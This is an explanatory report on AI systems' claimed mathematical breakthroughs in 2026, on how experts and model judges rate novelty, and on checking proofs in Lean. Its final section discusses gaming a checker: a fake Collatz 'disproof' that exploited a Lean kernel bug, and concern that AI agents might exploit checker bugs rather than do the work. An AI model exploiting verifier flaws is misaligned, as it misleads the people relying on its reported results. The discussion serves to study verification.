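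Nine leading mathematicians confirmed and simplified the proof in a companion paper. Tim Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's most prestigious journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques on another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. The numbers from 1 to 10 have 19 different sums of pairs and 42 different products, while the first ten powers of two have 55 sums and 19 products. The conjecture was that at least one of the two counts is always nearly as large as possible. The four found sets of real numbers for which neither count is that large, but the question is still open for whole numbers.

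The unit distance problem clearly meets the second sense of "beyond", because capable people had tried to solve it and failed. They may have failed partly because they believed the conjecture and so had little reason to look for a counterexample. The model's contribution was to connect two fields. Wolf had complained in 2025 that language models did not do this.

### Ten results in August

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. OpenAI wrote that none of the problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) reports that one result was the first improvement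 since 1978 to the limit on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions.

One of the ten concerned a problem that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for years. Suppose a referee questions two players who can't talk to each other, and their best strategy wins 90% of the time. Their chance of winning 100 separate games is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. But if the referee asks all the questions at once, the players can coordinate their answers across games and may do better. Ran Raz had proved that for ordinary players, the chance of winning every game still falls exponentially as the number of games grows. For players who share entangled quantum particles, Yuen proved in 2016 only that it falls as a power of the number of games, which is much slower. The model proved that it falls exponentially for entangled players too.

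In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote that the proof starts where his own paper left off and overcomes the limits of his strategy with tricks that are "probably known, in some collective fashion," to specialists in neighbouring fields. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier, and it had made little progress. He presumed the proof was correct, but he could not yet see why anyone would have thought of the approach, or what else it might be used to prove.

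This case resembles the unit distance problem in that people already had the pieces, but nobody had put them together.

Levent Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Alpöge's report that Fable solved five within a day, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable and Astra found basically the same argument for only one of the five. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, complained that OpenAI had not run this comparison itself.

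Marcus's complaint weakens the claim that Astra was far ahead of other models, but not the evidence that AI can solve such problems, since a second company's model solved half of the ten problems, mostly by different approaches. Alpöge had an advantage, however, because he knew that a model could solve all ten.

### The October release

OpenAI began training another internal model on 28 August. By 21 September the model had resolved a Millennium Prize problem about the flow of fluids and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers by the model.

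Accounts differ on how many results these papers contain. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups, and most accounts use that number. Quanta Magazine counts 377, and OpenAI's announcement gives no total. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and Leech and colleagues note that another 27% settle only special cases, so the exact count matters little.

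Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The fluid-flow proof had needed 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an October result cost $100 to $1,000 on average.

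### Old ideas and a strange new code

The most celebrated result of the release is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the size of the error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 160 years, places them all on the line at ½. The weaker "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" only rules out zeros near the edges. The model proved that there are none beyond 7/8, and symmetry then rules out any below 1/8. Previously, mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing region along each edge.

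For primes up to 10^80, of which there are more than 10^77, this limits the error to roughly 10^70, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10^40. The model's proof is 199 pages long. According to OpenAI, the model did not find it by its standard procedure, so it may have used far more computing than the average result. A Lean version of the proof confirms the theorem.

Mathematicians had expected that any proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof partly uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Leech and colleagues add that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Maksym Radziwiłł, another number theorist whose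 techniques the proof uses, still called the result's implications "staggering", because most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from it. An internal Claude model proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis itself the following month.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to be the opposite case. The conjecture concerns problems like one in which each person in a large network must choose one of many colours. Each rule links two people and fixes which colour one must choose, given the other's choice. If all the rules can be obeyed at once, it is easy to find a way to do so by choosing a colour for one person, following the rules from there, and starting again with another colour if they lead to a contradiction.

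Subhash Khot's 2002 conjecture is that the problem becomes extremely hard once people have to break a few rules. If it is true, then with enough colours it is NP-hard even to distinguish a network in which people could obey 99% of the rules from one in which they could obey at most 1%. NP-hard means that no fast method exists unless one exists for a huge class of other problems that computer scientists consider intractable. The conjecture also implies that for many practical optimisation problems, the standard approximations are the best any fast method can achieve.

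Proofs in this field often use an error-correcting code, which encodes a message with enough redundancy that a tester can check it by reading only a few symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her text messages, in which she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She called the code "alien craziness", and it was neither of the two that specialists normally use.

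Her verdict is good evidence that the idea was unfamiliar to someone who knew the field well. But it was a first impression, formed when almost nobody had understood the proof. Moshkovitz complained that the paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and that nobody could read the paper without AI's help. She also thought there might be another proof, based on a more natural code that people already knew. The Lean version can confirm that the theorem is true, but not that the code is new.

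The Riemann and Unique Games results both count as "beyond" in the second sense, because many able people had worked on each problem for years or generations.

### Two companies prove VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into one number. For a 2×2 grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas also look almost the same for larger grids, but a computer can calculate a 100×100 determinant in about a million steps, while the best known methods for the permanent need around 2^100, which is more than 10^30. Valiant conjectured that no method using only addition and multiplication can calculate the permanent in a number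 of steps that grows as a fixed power of the grid's size.

Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of about *n* to the power (log *n*)^(1/3) steps for an *n*×*n* grid, leaving out a constant. That exponent grows very slowly but without limit, which is enough to prove the conjecture. The true number of steps is probably far larger.

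AI had been improving a closely related result for weeks. One way to calculate the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid is to rewrite it as the determinant of a larger grid, and researchers want to know how large that grid must be. Before October, the best proof showed that its side must grow at least as fast as *n*². A paper in OpenAI's October release raised this to *n*³, and the November proofs showed that the side must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*.

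Both teams' proofs appear to compress the calculation and then use diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century method that builds something different from every item on a list. Aaronson calls it "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof used Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley developed largely to answer this question. The problem therefore meets the second sense as clearly as any. If the two companies' models worked independently, the result was also unlikely to be luck, although hearing that a proof exists can encourage another team to keep looking.

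### Five pages on invariant subspaces

When you spin a globe, its axis stays in place. The flat plane through the equator also stays in place as a whole, although every point in it except the center moves. Mathematicians call the axis and the plane invariant subspaces. With complex numbers, every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space leaves at least one line in place (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026), which lets mathematicians break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. For decades they had asked whether something similar holds in Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space that still has lengths and angles.

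Mathematicians had already come close to solving the problem. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built transformations with no invariant subspace in Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each posted a paper claiming that an invariant subspace always exists in Hilbert space.

On 2 December, Anthropic released a five-page paper in which an internal Claude model proved that the invariant subspace problem has a negative answer, by constructing a bounded linear transformation of Hilbert space with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside test of the Lean version of the proof. The auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through three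 separate proof checkers and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert space.

The auditors also checked the condition that the subspaces be closed, meaning that they contain all their limit points. Without it, the answer would be yes, because you could take any point other than the origin, apply the transformation repeatedly, and collect every finite combination of the results. They confirmed that the Lean proof fails without this condition, as it should. Within days, the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation that people can follow, though journal review was still pending.

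This is another case of the second sense. It also bears on whether AI merely does human work faster. A five-page proof contains no enormous calculation, so people lacked the idea rather than the time to write it out. The model may still have searched through a vast number of bad ideas to find the right one.

### Neglect and unreported failures

AI could solve many of the early Erdős problems, and probably some of the October ones, because mathematicians had neglected them. A contributor to the discussion that thezvi collected joked that an AI result in someone else's field looks like the end of mathematics, while one in your own field means that AI has beaten Dan, the only person who seriously tried the problem in the last ten years.

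Moshkovitz, Yuen and Mulmuley had each spent years on the problems, and mathematicians had worked on the zeros of the zeta function since the nineteenth century, so the joke doesn't fit the leading cases.

Tao's complaint about unannounced failures is harder to answer. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the August team had tried other major problems without success. In *OpenAI, updated*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (blogging as Persiflage, 2026) passed on a rumour, which he considered plausible, that the team had tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions.

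OpenAI put the computing cost of the ten successful solutions at about $2,000, or $200 each. If the rumour of 500 attempts is true and each cost $200, the total was about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. Failed attempts may well have cost more than successful ones. The $10,000 figure happens to match the estimate for Astra on the Erdős benchmark, but both figures are very uncertain.

Even if the rumour is true, the ten successes were not luck, since nobody can guess a long proof by trying 500 problems.

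### How much people contributed

In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to settle a question that Yurii Nesterov had raised in 1983, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* recounts. The question was about a method that finds the lowest point of a landscape by taking longer steps when the previous steps were long. Nobody had proved that the method always settles at the bottom instead of overshooting back and forth. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but some of the parts before each mistake were useful, so Ryu put the correct parts into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later.

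In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Aaronson calls finding a faster method a huge problem that had been open for decades. The three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

| Result | Human contribution besides choosing the problem |
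|---|---|
| Nesterov's method (October 2025) | Checked each attempt and selected the parts to keep |
| Erdős problem 728 (January 2026) | Misled the model about the difficulty and asked for repeated checks |
| OpenAI's ten results (August) | Prepared the manuscripts with the model |
| Most of OpenAI's October release | Wrote one prompt |
| Minimum spanning trees (November) | Checked, simplified and clarified the argument |
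| Invariant subspaces (December) | Confirmed the argument and improved the presentation |

Human contributions to the mathematics itself shrank greatly in little more than a year, but the main evidence for this is the companies' own accounts. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the October results. Choosing the model, the prompt and the amount of computing can also take skill. In Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Calegari wrote that Alpöge had perhaps done more than any other individual to get new theorems out of AI. He could not tell how much of this was due to skill and how much to better models and more computing, and guessed "surely some of both".

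People chose the problem in every case in the table, so Wolf's objection that machines only answer other people's questions still applies. One earlier result comes closer to answering it. In October 2025 five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of card shuffles with a particularly complicated set of shuffles between them. When the number of cards was a power of two, the program it wrote shrank to about five lines. The mathematicians studied these lines and found that the shuffles formed enormous cubes in many dimensions, a pattern that nobody had asked about. One of them, Geordie Williamson, said it had been "in front of our nose" for 50 years. The mathematicians still had to recognise that the system's example was interesting.

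### Whether people would have found the answers anyway

Specialists think people were close to some of these results. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that quantum computers have no large advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with an internal Claude model. Researchers had been proving special cases as recently as August. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that people would "very likely" have succeeded given some more years.

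Computer scientists were also making progress on Unique Games. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three of them rushed to publish a milestone result when rumours of OpenAI's proof spread in September. They reached that result without OpenAI's proof, but they may still have been many years from a complete proof of their own.

More time would have helped less where specialists expected the wrong answer, as most did in believing Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Aaronson reports that the October release also settled a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and that the answer was the opposite of what most people expected. Spending years trying to prove a false statement can reveal that it is false, but it may only produce more failed proofs.

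The statistician Nate Silver asked how AI's results would compare with what mathematicians could do with the same money and strong incentives, a comparison nobody has tested. Thezvi answered that money would help little in the short term, because there are few good mathematicians, they already work hard, and training more takes years.

So none of these cases shows that a single answer was out of humans' practical reach, the third sense of "beyond". Taken together, the results are stronger evidence. In the 20 months up to August 2025, 111 Erdős problems went from open to solved on Bloom's website, some because someone had rediscovered an old solution. OpenAI's model resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in under four weeks. The two sets of problems are not equally hard, but it is hard to see how mathematicians could have matched that pace across so many fields, even if they would eventually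 have solved every problem.

### Discoveries outside mathematics

Computer security is the field most like mathematics, because a test quickly shows whether an attack works. Thezvi writes that Anthropic's Mythos model can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into an attack without being told where to look. Other models often find the same flaws once someone points them to the right code, much as Fable solved half of OpenAI's August problems. Such flaws are normally beyond people only in the first sense, that nobody had reported them.

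In biology, AI's role is often narrower. In 2020 a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network on its measurements of how well about 2,300 molecules stopped bacteria from growing, then used the network to rank about 6,000 other known compounds. The ranking led the team to halicin, which researchers had once studied as a treatment for diabetes. The team found that halicin killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, which nobody had known. But the network had only ranked an existing list, and the team needed laboratory tests to establish whether its prediction was right.

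In 2025, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, a more open-ended question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. His team had spent years finding the answer and had not yet published it. Within two days the system suggested the same explanation, that the pieces use tails from different viruses. But the team had described part of the mechanism in a 2023 paper, which the system could have used, so the exercise was in effect a test on a single question whose answer was already known and partly published.

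Penadés could recognise the right hypothesis only because his team had already done the experiments. Checking a new explanation in biology may take months or years of laboratory work, while a Lean proof confirms a theorem the day it appears. The fact that AI has fewer confirmed discoveries in biology than in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that its ideas in biology are worse.

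## How experts judge whether an AI's idea is new

A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but only people who know the field can judge whether the idea behind it is new. Even a correct solution to a famous problem may use only methods mathematicians already knew.

### Three questions about a method

Thomas Bloom helped choose the problems for FrontierMath: Open Problems. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, he encouraged readers to look beyond the score and ask three questions about each solution.

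1. Is the method new, or does it combine existing ideas?
2. Does it lead to solutions of other problems?
3. Does it change how mathematicians understand an area, or is it a trick that works only once?

Bloom explains the first question using the convex hull, which is the region inside a rubber band stretched around a set of points. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), this region is a triangle. The point (1, 1) is inside it because you can make it by mixing half of the first corner with a quarter of each of the others. The point (3, 3) can't be made by mixing the corners, because its coordinates add up to 6 and no corner's coordinates add up to more than 4.

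Bloom pictures what mathematicians already know as points with a band stretched around them. Mathematicians specialise so narrowly that they have left many gaps inside the band, and he considers AI very good at filling these by connecting distant results. He asks whether AI can also reach beyond the band. The OMEGA benchmark similarly separates problems that require combining methods from problems that require a different method.

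The picture is hard to apply because mathematical ideas don't have coordinates. Every theorem also follows from axioms by small logical steps. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, points out in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that a computer or a monkey could start from the axioms and apply the rules of deduction forever. If each step counts as combining existing ideas, no theorem lies outside the band. The answer to Bloom's first question therefore depends on how large a leap someone counts as a combination.

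### Whether combining ideas counts

In a podcast with Epoch AI in early 2026, Litt said that applying a well-known technique and developing a new one lie on a continuum, and that a new technique is arguably a hundred different things put together. He thought time was at least part of what it takes to develop one, since his own ideas usually came after months with a problem.

If we dismiss AI's solutions as recombination, we could arguably dismiss most human discoveries for the same reason. Descartes combined algebra and geometry, both already old, when he described curves with equations, yet coordinates are among the most useful ideas in mathematics.

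An expert can recognise the methods in an AI's solution and still consider it creative. Roman Sauer did so in his reaction to OpenAI's October release, published in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He repeated the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of his own is to replace a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. He found that trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He recognised these ingredients better than almost anyone, and still called the solutions "deeply creative".

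People can describe the same proof as both a new method and a connection. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that an AI seems to have used a "totally new method" for problems of that kind, and then calls the AI's idea a connection. Terence Tao said the people who had tried the problem all took a slightly wrong turn at the first move.

The reply shows that AI's solutions can deserve the same credit as human ones, but not that AI has kinds of ideas that people could not have had. It makes the second claim harder to establish, because AI's methods look less like something beyond good human work the more closely they resemble it.

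### Before and after the October release

Opinions about AI's ideas date quickly, so it matters when each person gave theirs.

| Date (2026) | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Litt, to Epoch AI | Models had not really solved problems that required creativity |
| July | Bloom | AI had so far used existing ideas and techniques, though often in unexpected ways |
| 14 August | Epoch AI | AI's mathematical insights were of a kind that people regularly have |
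| 14 September | Litt | AI was arguably weaker than people at building theories and asking questions |
| 7 October | Dana Moshkovitz | The Unique Games proof invented a completely new code |
| 9 October | Aaronson | OpenAI's 372 results contained "clever new ideas" |

The July and August judgements that AI had produced nothing beyond known techniques or ordinary human insights came before the October release. Epoch AI's judgement was also second-hand, a summary of how mathematicians seemed to describe AI's work.

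Moshkovitz's verdict on the code is one sign of unfamiliar methods in the release. Another is a faster way to multiply large *n*×*n* matrices, which Aaronson singled out. It needs about *n*^2.25 steps, compared with the earlier record of about *n*^2.37, and he wrote that it takes a completely different approach from the earlier methods.

Another paper in the release settles a version of a problem David Hilbert posed in 1900. The question in this version is whether any procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the problem had stayed open because nobody had found the right kind of formula to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. The model's proof avoids that step. Specialists had not taken this approach, which is some evidence that the idea is new, though the proof could still consist of familiar parts.

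Bloom's second question is easier to answer, because people can look for later work that uses the method. He wrote that the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture had given researchers in combinatorics new tools from class field theory, a branch of number theory. He and three other mathematicians then used related techniques on Erdős's conjecture about sums and products. The counterexample therefore did well on the second question, even though Bloom counted it among the results that used existing ideas.

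Leech and colleagues rate the proof that the zeta function has no zeros beyond 7/8 as low in originality but unprecedented in significance. They list a follow-up paper and four other papers in the release that cite it. The proof about Hilbert's problem also relies on two other new results from the release. A model's use of its own theorems is some evidence that they are useful, but the evidence is stronger when people can apply a method too. The chess experiment similarly tested whether grandmasters could use AlphaZero's concepts in new positions.

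Bloom's third question can't be answered until people understand the proofs. On 7 October, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of them had yet been understood. His remark two days later about clever new ideas was therefore partly a prediction that mathematicians would do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas once they had understood them.

### Judging in retrospect

Bloom warns that the importance of a solution may take years or decades to become clear. In 1831 a referee for the French Academy of Sciences rejected a paper by Évariste Galois because he could not follow it, but its ideas later became a foundation of modern algebra. So Moshkovitz's complaint that OpenAI's paper is almost unreadable is a poor guide to how valuable the paper's strange code will be.

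Litt similarly writes in Epoch AI's commentary that many of the open problems, especially those that ask for a new record, "can only really be evaluated in retrospect". People can tell only afterward whether a model did something new or just scaled up existing ideas or computing power. The search for an elliptic curve of rank 30 turned out to be a case of scaling up, although Epoch AI had hoped it would need a new idea.

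Specialists can also be wrong about which problems need new ideas. The board chose problems that seemed likely to be beyond current techniques, but Bloom acknowledged that some might have simple solutions. Leech and colleagues quote Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving the October result about the zeta function without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Solving a problem that experts expected to need a new concept is therefore weak evidence that the solver found one.

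### The moving bar

Litt told Epoch AI that judging only afterwards has a drawback, because once people see a model's proof, they can decide that the problem wasn't so hard after all.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which someone says AI will deserve attention when it achieves a certain thing, then, once it does, denies ever having doubted it and names something else. He suggests imagining how the latest news would have looked twenty years earlier. In November he ironically titled his post about the Riemann hypothesis *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), using a 2021 phrase for language models that supposedly string words together without understanding them. Many readers missed the irony and scolded him for belittling the models.

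A proof that nobody had written before cannot literally be parroting. But his complaint doesn't settle whether the proof's method is new. People in 2006 would have been astonished if a machine had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and they could still have asked how it did so. Bloom posed his three questions in July, so asking them about the October results doesn't change the standard after the fact.

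One protection is to state the standard in advance. In March 2025, Litt started a discussion on social media to challenge predictions about AI that he considered exaggerated. The discussion led to a bet about whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and by August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

In Epoch AI's commentary, Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, also expected at least one dramatic result from AI within a year. But he thought that for at least that long, AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and mostly produce counterexamples or rare objects. The 199-page proof of a general theorem about the zeta function came within about three months.

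Tim Gowers applied a different test, the volume of results, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He argued on 12 August that models could not yet be better than all people at all of mathematics, because they work so fast that, if they were, there would have been "much more of a flood of results". He said he expected his remarks to date quickly. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released 722 papers in one day. That release removes his reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that models are better than all people at all of mathematics, since a system could produce that many papers by being very good at only some kinds.

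### Rating ideas before and after people try them

Researchers have also tried to measure novelty by asking specialists to rate ideas without telling them the source. In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers. Forty-nine of them each wrote a research proposal on one of seven topics, such as how to make models state fewer falsehoods. A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The team used a model to rewrite all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers then rated them from 1 to 10.

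The reviewers gave the AI's proposals an average novelty score of 5.64 and the human proposals 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They considered the AI's proposals slightly less feasible.

This comparison may have favored the AI. Most of the human writers came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their own ideas. The AI system generated about 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and kept the best. A proposal also contains no results, so an idea may look original because specialists had seen no reason to try it.

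The same team tested this in a 2025 follow-up. Forty-three researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal, then described the results in a four-page paper. Other specialists reviewed the papers without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed the idea. Ratings fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones on every measure, including novelty. This closed the AI's earlier lead, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on many measures.

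Only 43 projects took part, so the slight human lead is uncertain. The fall in ratings is harder to dismiss, because the team compared ratings of the same ideas before and after they were carried out. It shows that a proposal can lose its high novelty score once people try it. Both experiments used a model from 2024, so they give little evidence of how original the leading models' ideas are in late 2026.

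### Whether models can judge novelty

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers of systems that propose research ideas often use another language model to judge how new the ideas are. Several studies suggest that these judges have consistent biases. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) reports that models tend to avoid the verdict "not novel" and look for something original even where there is nothing. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that they tend towards "medium novelty" even when their own reasoning supports a different rating. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that model judges rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while specialists preferred the questions that human authors had pursued.

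The research institute Ai2 published a larger test in October 2026. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, collected ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* gives the size of each group:

- 154 ideas from accepted papers with top ratings, whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed
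- 145 ideas from rejected papers with very low ratings, whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised
- 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received only a research area and an instruction to propose something novel

The team assumed that each generated idea was less novel than the praised human idea it was paired with. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the source of either idea. In 25 of them, the best model judge had failed to choose the human idea. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This doesn't contradict the Stanford ratings, because the human ideas here came from some of the conference's best papers, and the AI had only one quick attempt at each idea.

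Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic then acted as judges. Each saw every pair six times, three times in each order, and the idea it chose more often won. One version of the instructions told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another didn't mention the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. Leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs that included a generated idea by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, with ties counted as wrong. Its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so these changes show that the judge is unstable even if the team's assumption about the generated ideas is wrong.

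The usual way of validating a judge would not have revealed the problem. On pairs of human ideas, the same change moved GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about seven points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21, so GPT-5.4 looked like the steadier judge.

Giving the AI judges related papers did not reliably help. In one case, a judge agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After being given papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Its verdict on whether recombining known concepts counts as novel therefore depended on the papers it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, did worse with unlimited web searches than Claude Opus 4.6 did with five related abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Two specialised systems for judging novelty also did worse than a cheap, simple prompt.

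These weaknesses affect claims that one AI system has more original ideas than another. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models, rewording the instructions changed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. It also shifted the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points, which could easily be larger than a real improvement between two versions of a system.

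## Checking answers that people cannot follow

A computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it. The most extreme case so far is the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026 in more than 17 million lines of Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

A person, an ordinary program or an AI model can write a Lean proof, and the check doesn't depend on how they found it. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step of the finished proof and accepts it only if it follows from the axioms or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, if a proof has established that the square of every even number is even and that 6 is even, it can conclude that the square of 6 is even, because "6 is even" exactly matches the condition in the first statement. A long proof consists of a huge number of such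 steps.

Lean proofs can cite any theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which has nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). If a proof needs a theorem that Mathlib lacks, the author has to prove that theorem too. This is the main reason the Lean version of OpenAI's unit distance proof is so long.

People used to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

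### What people still have to trust

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard's Lean version looks right but doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This mistake makes the statement impossible to prove, but other mistakes make a statement easier to prove, and Lean would then accept a proof of something other than the intended theorem.

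An expert could spot Buzzard's mistake in two lines, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups. He also found that about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code in OpenAI's October release had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

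A Lean proof also may not confirm the written argument published with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. A Lean proof can establish a theorem even if the written explanation contains a mistake.

The axioms are easier to inspect. Lean's three standard axioms let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, treat equivalent objects as the same, and choose an element from any nonempty collection. A command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so an extra one is hard to hide.

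The checker may have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number by repeatedly halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI's help, that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It also got past an outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug, as Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura explains (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). His team pushed a fix for the kernel bug within an hour of receiving a short demonstration of it.

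The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that the kernel missed (Paulson 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). But two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI model had found several more kernel bugs, and that nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker does help, although it failed in the one case that attracted public attention.

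Lean's developers responded by adding con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close human supervision. Bugs in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so the developers also produced a version in another programming language.

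Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the work. Joachim Breitner, who supervised con-leche, had not seen any agent try this unless asked to (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Aaronson observed in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been wrong.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

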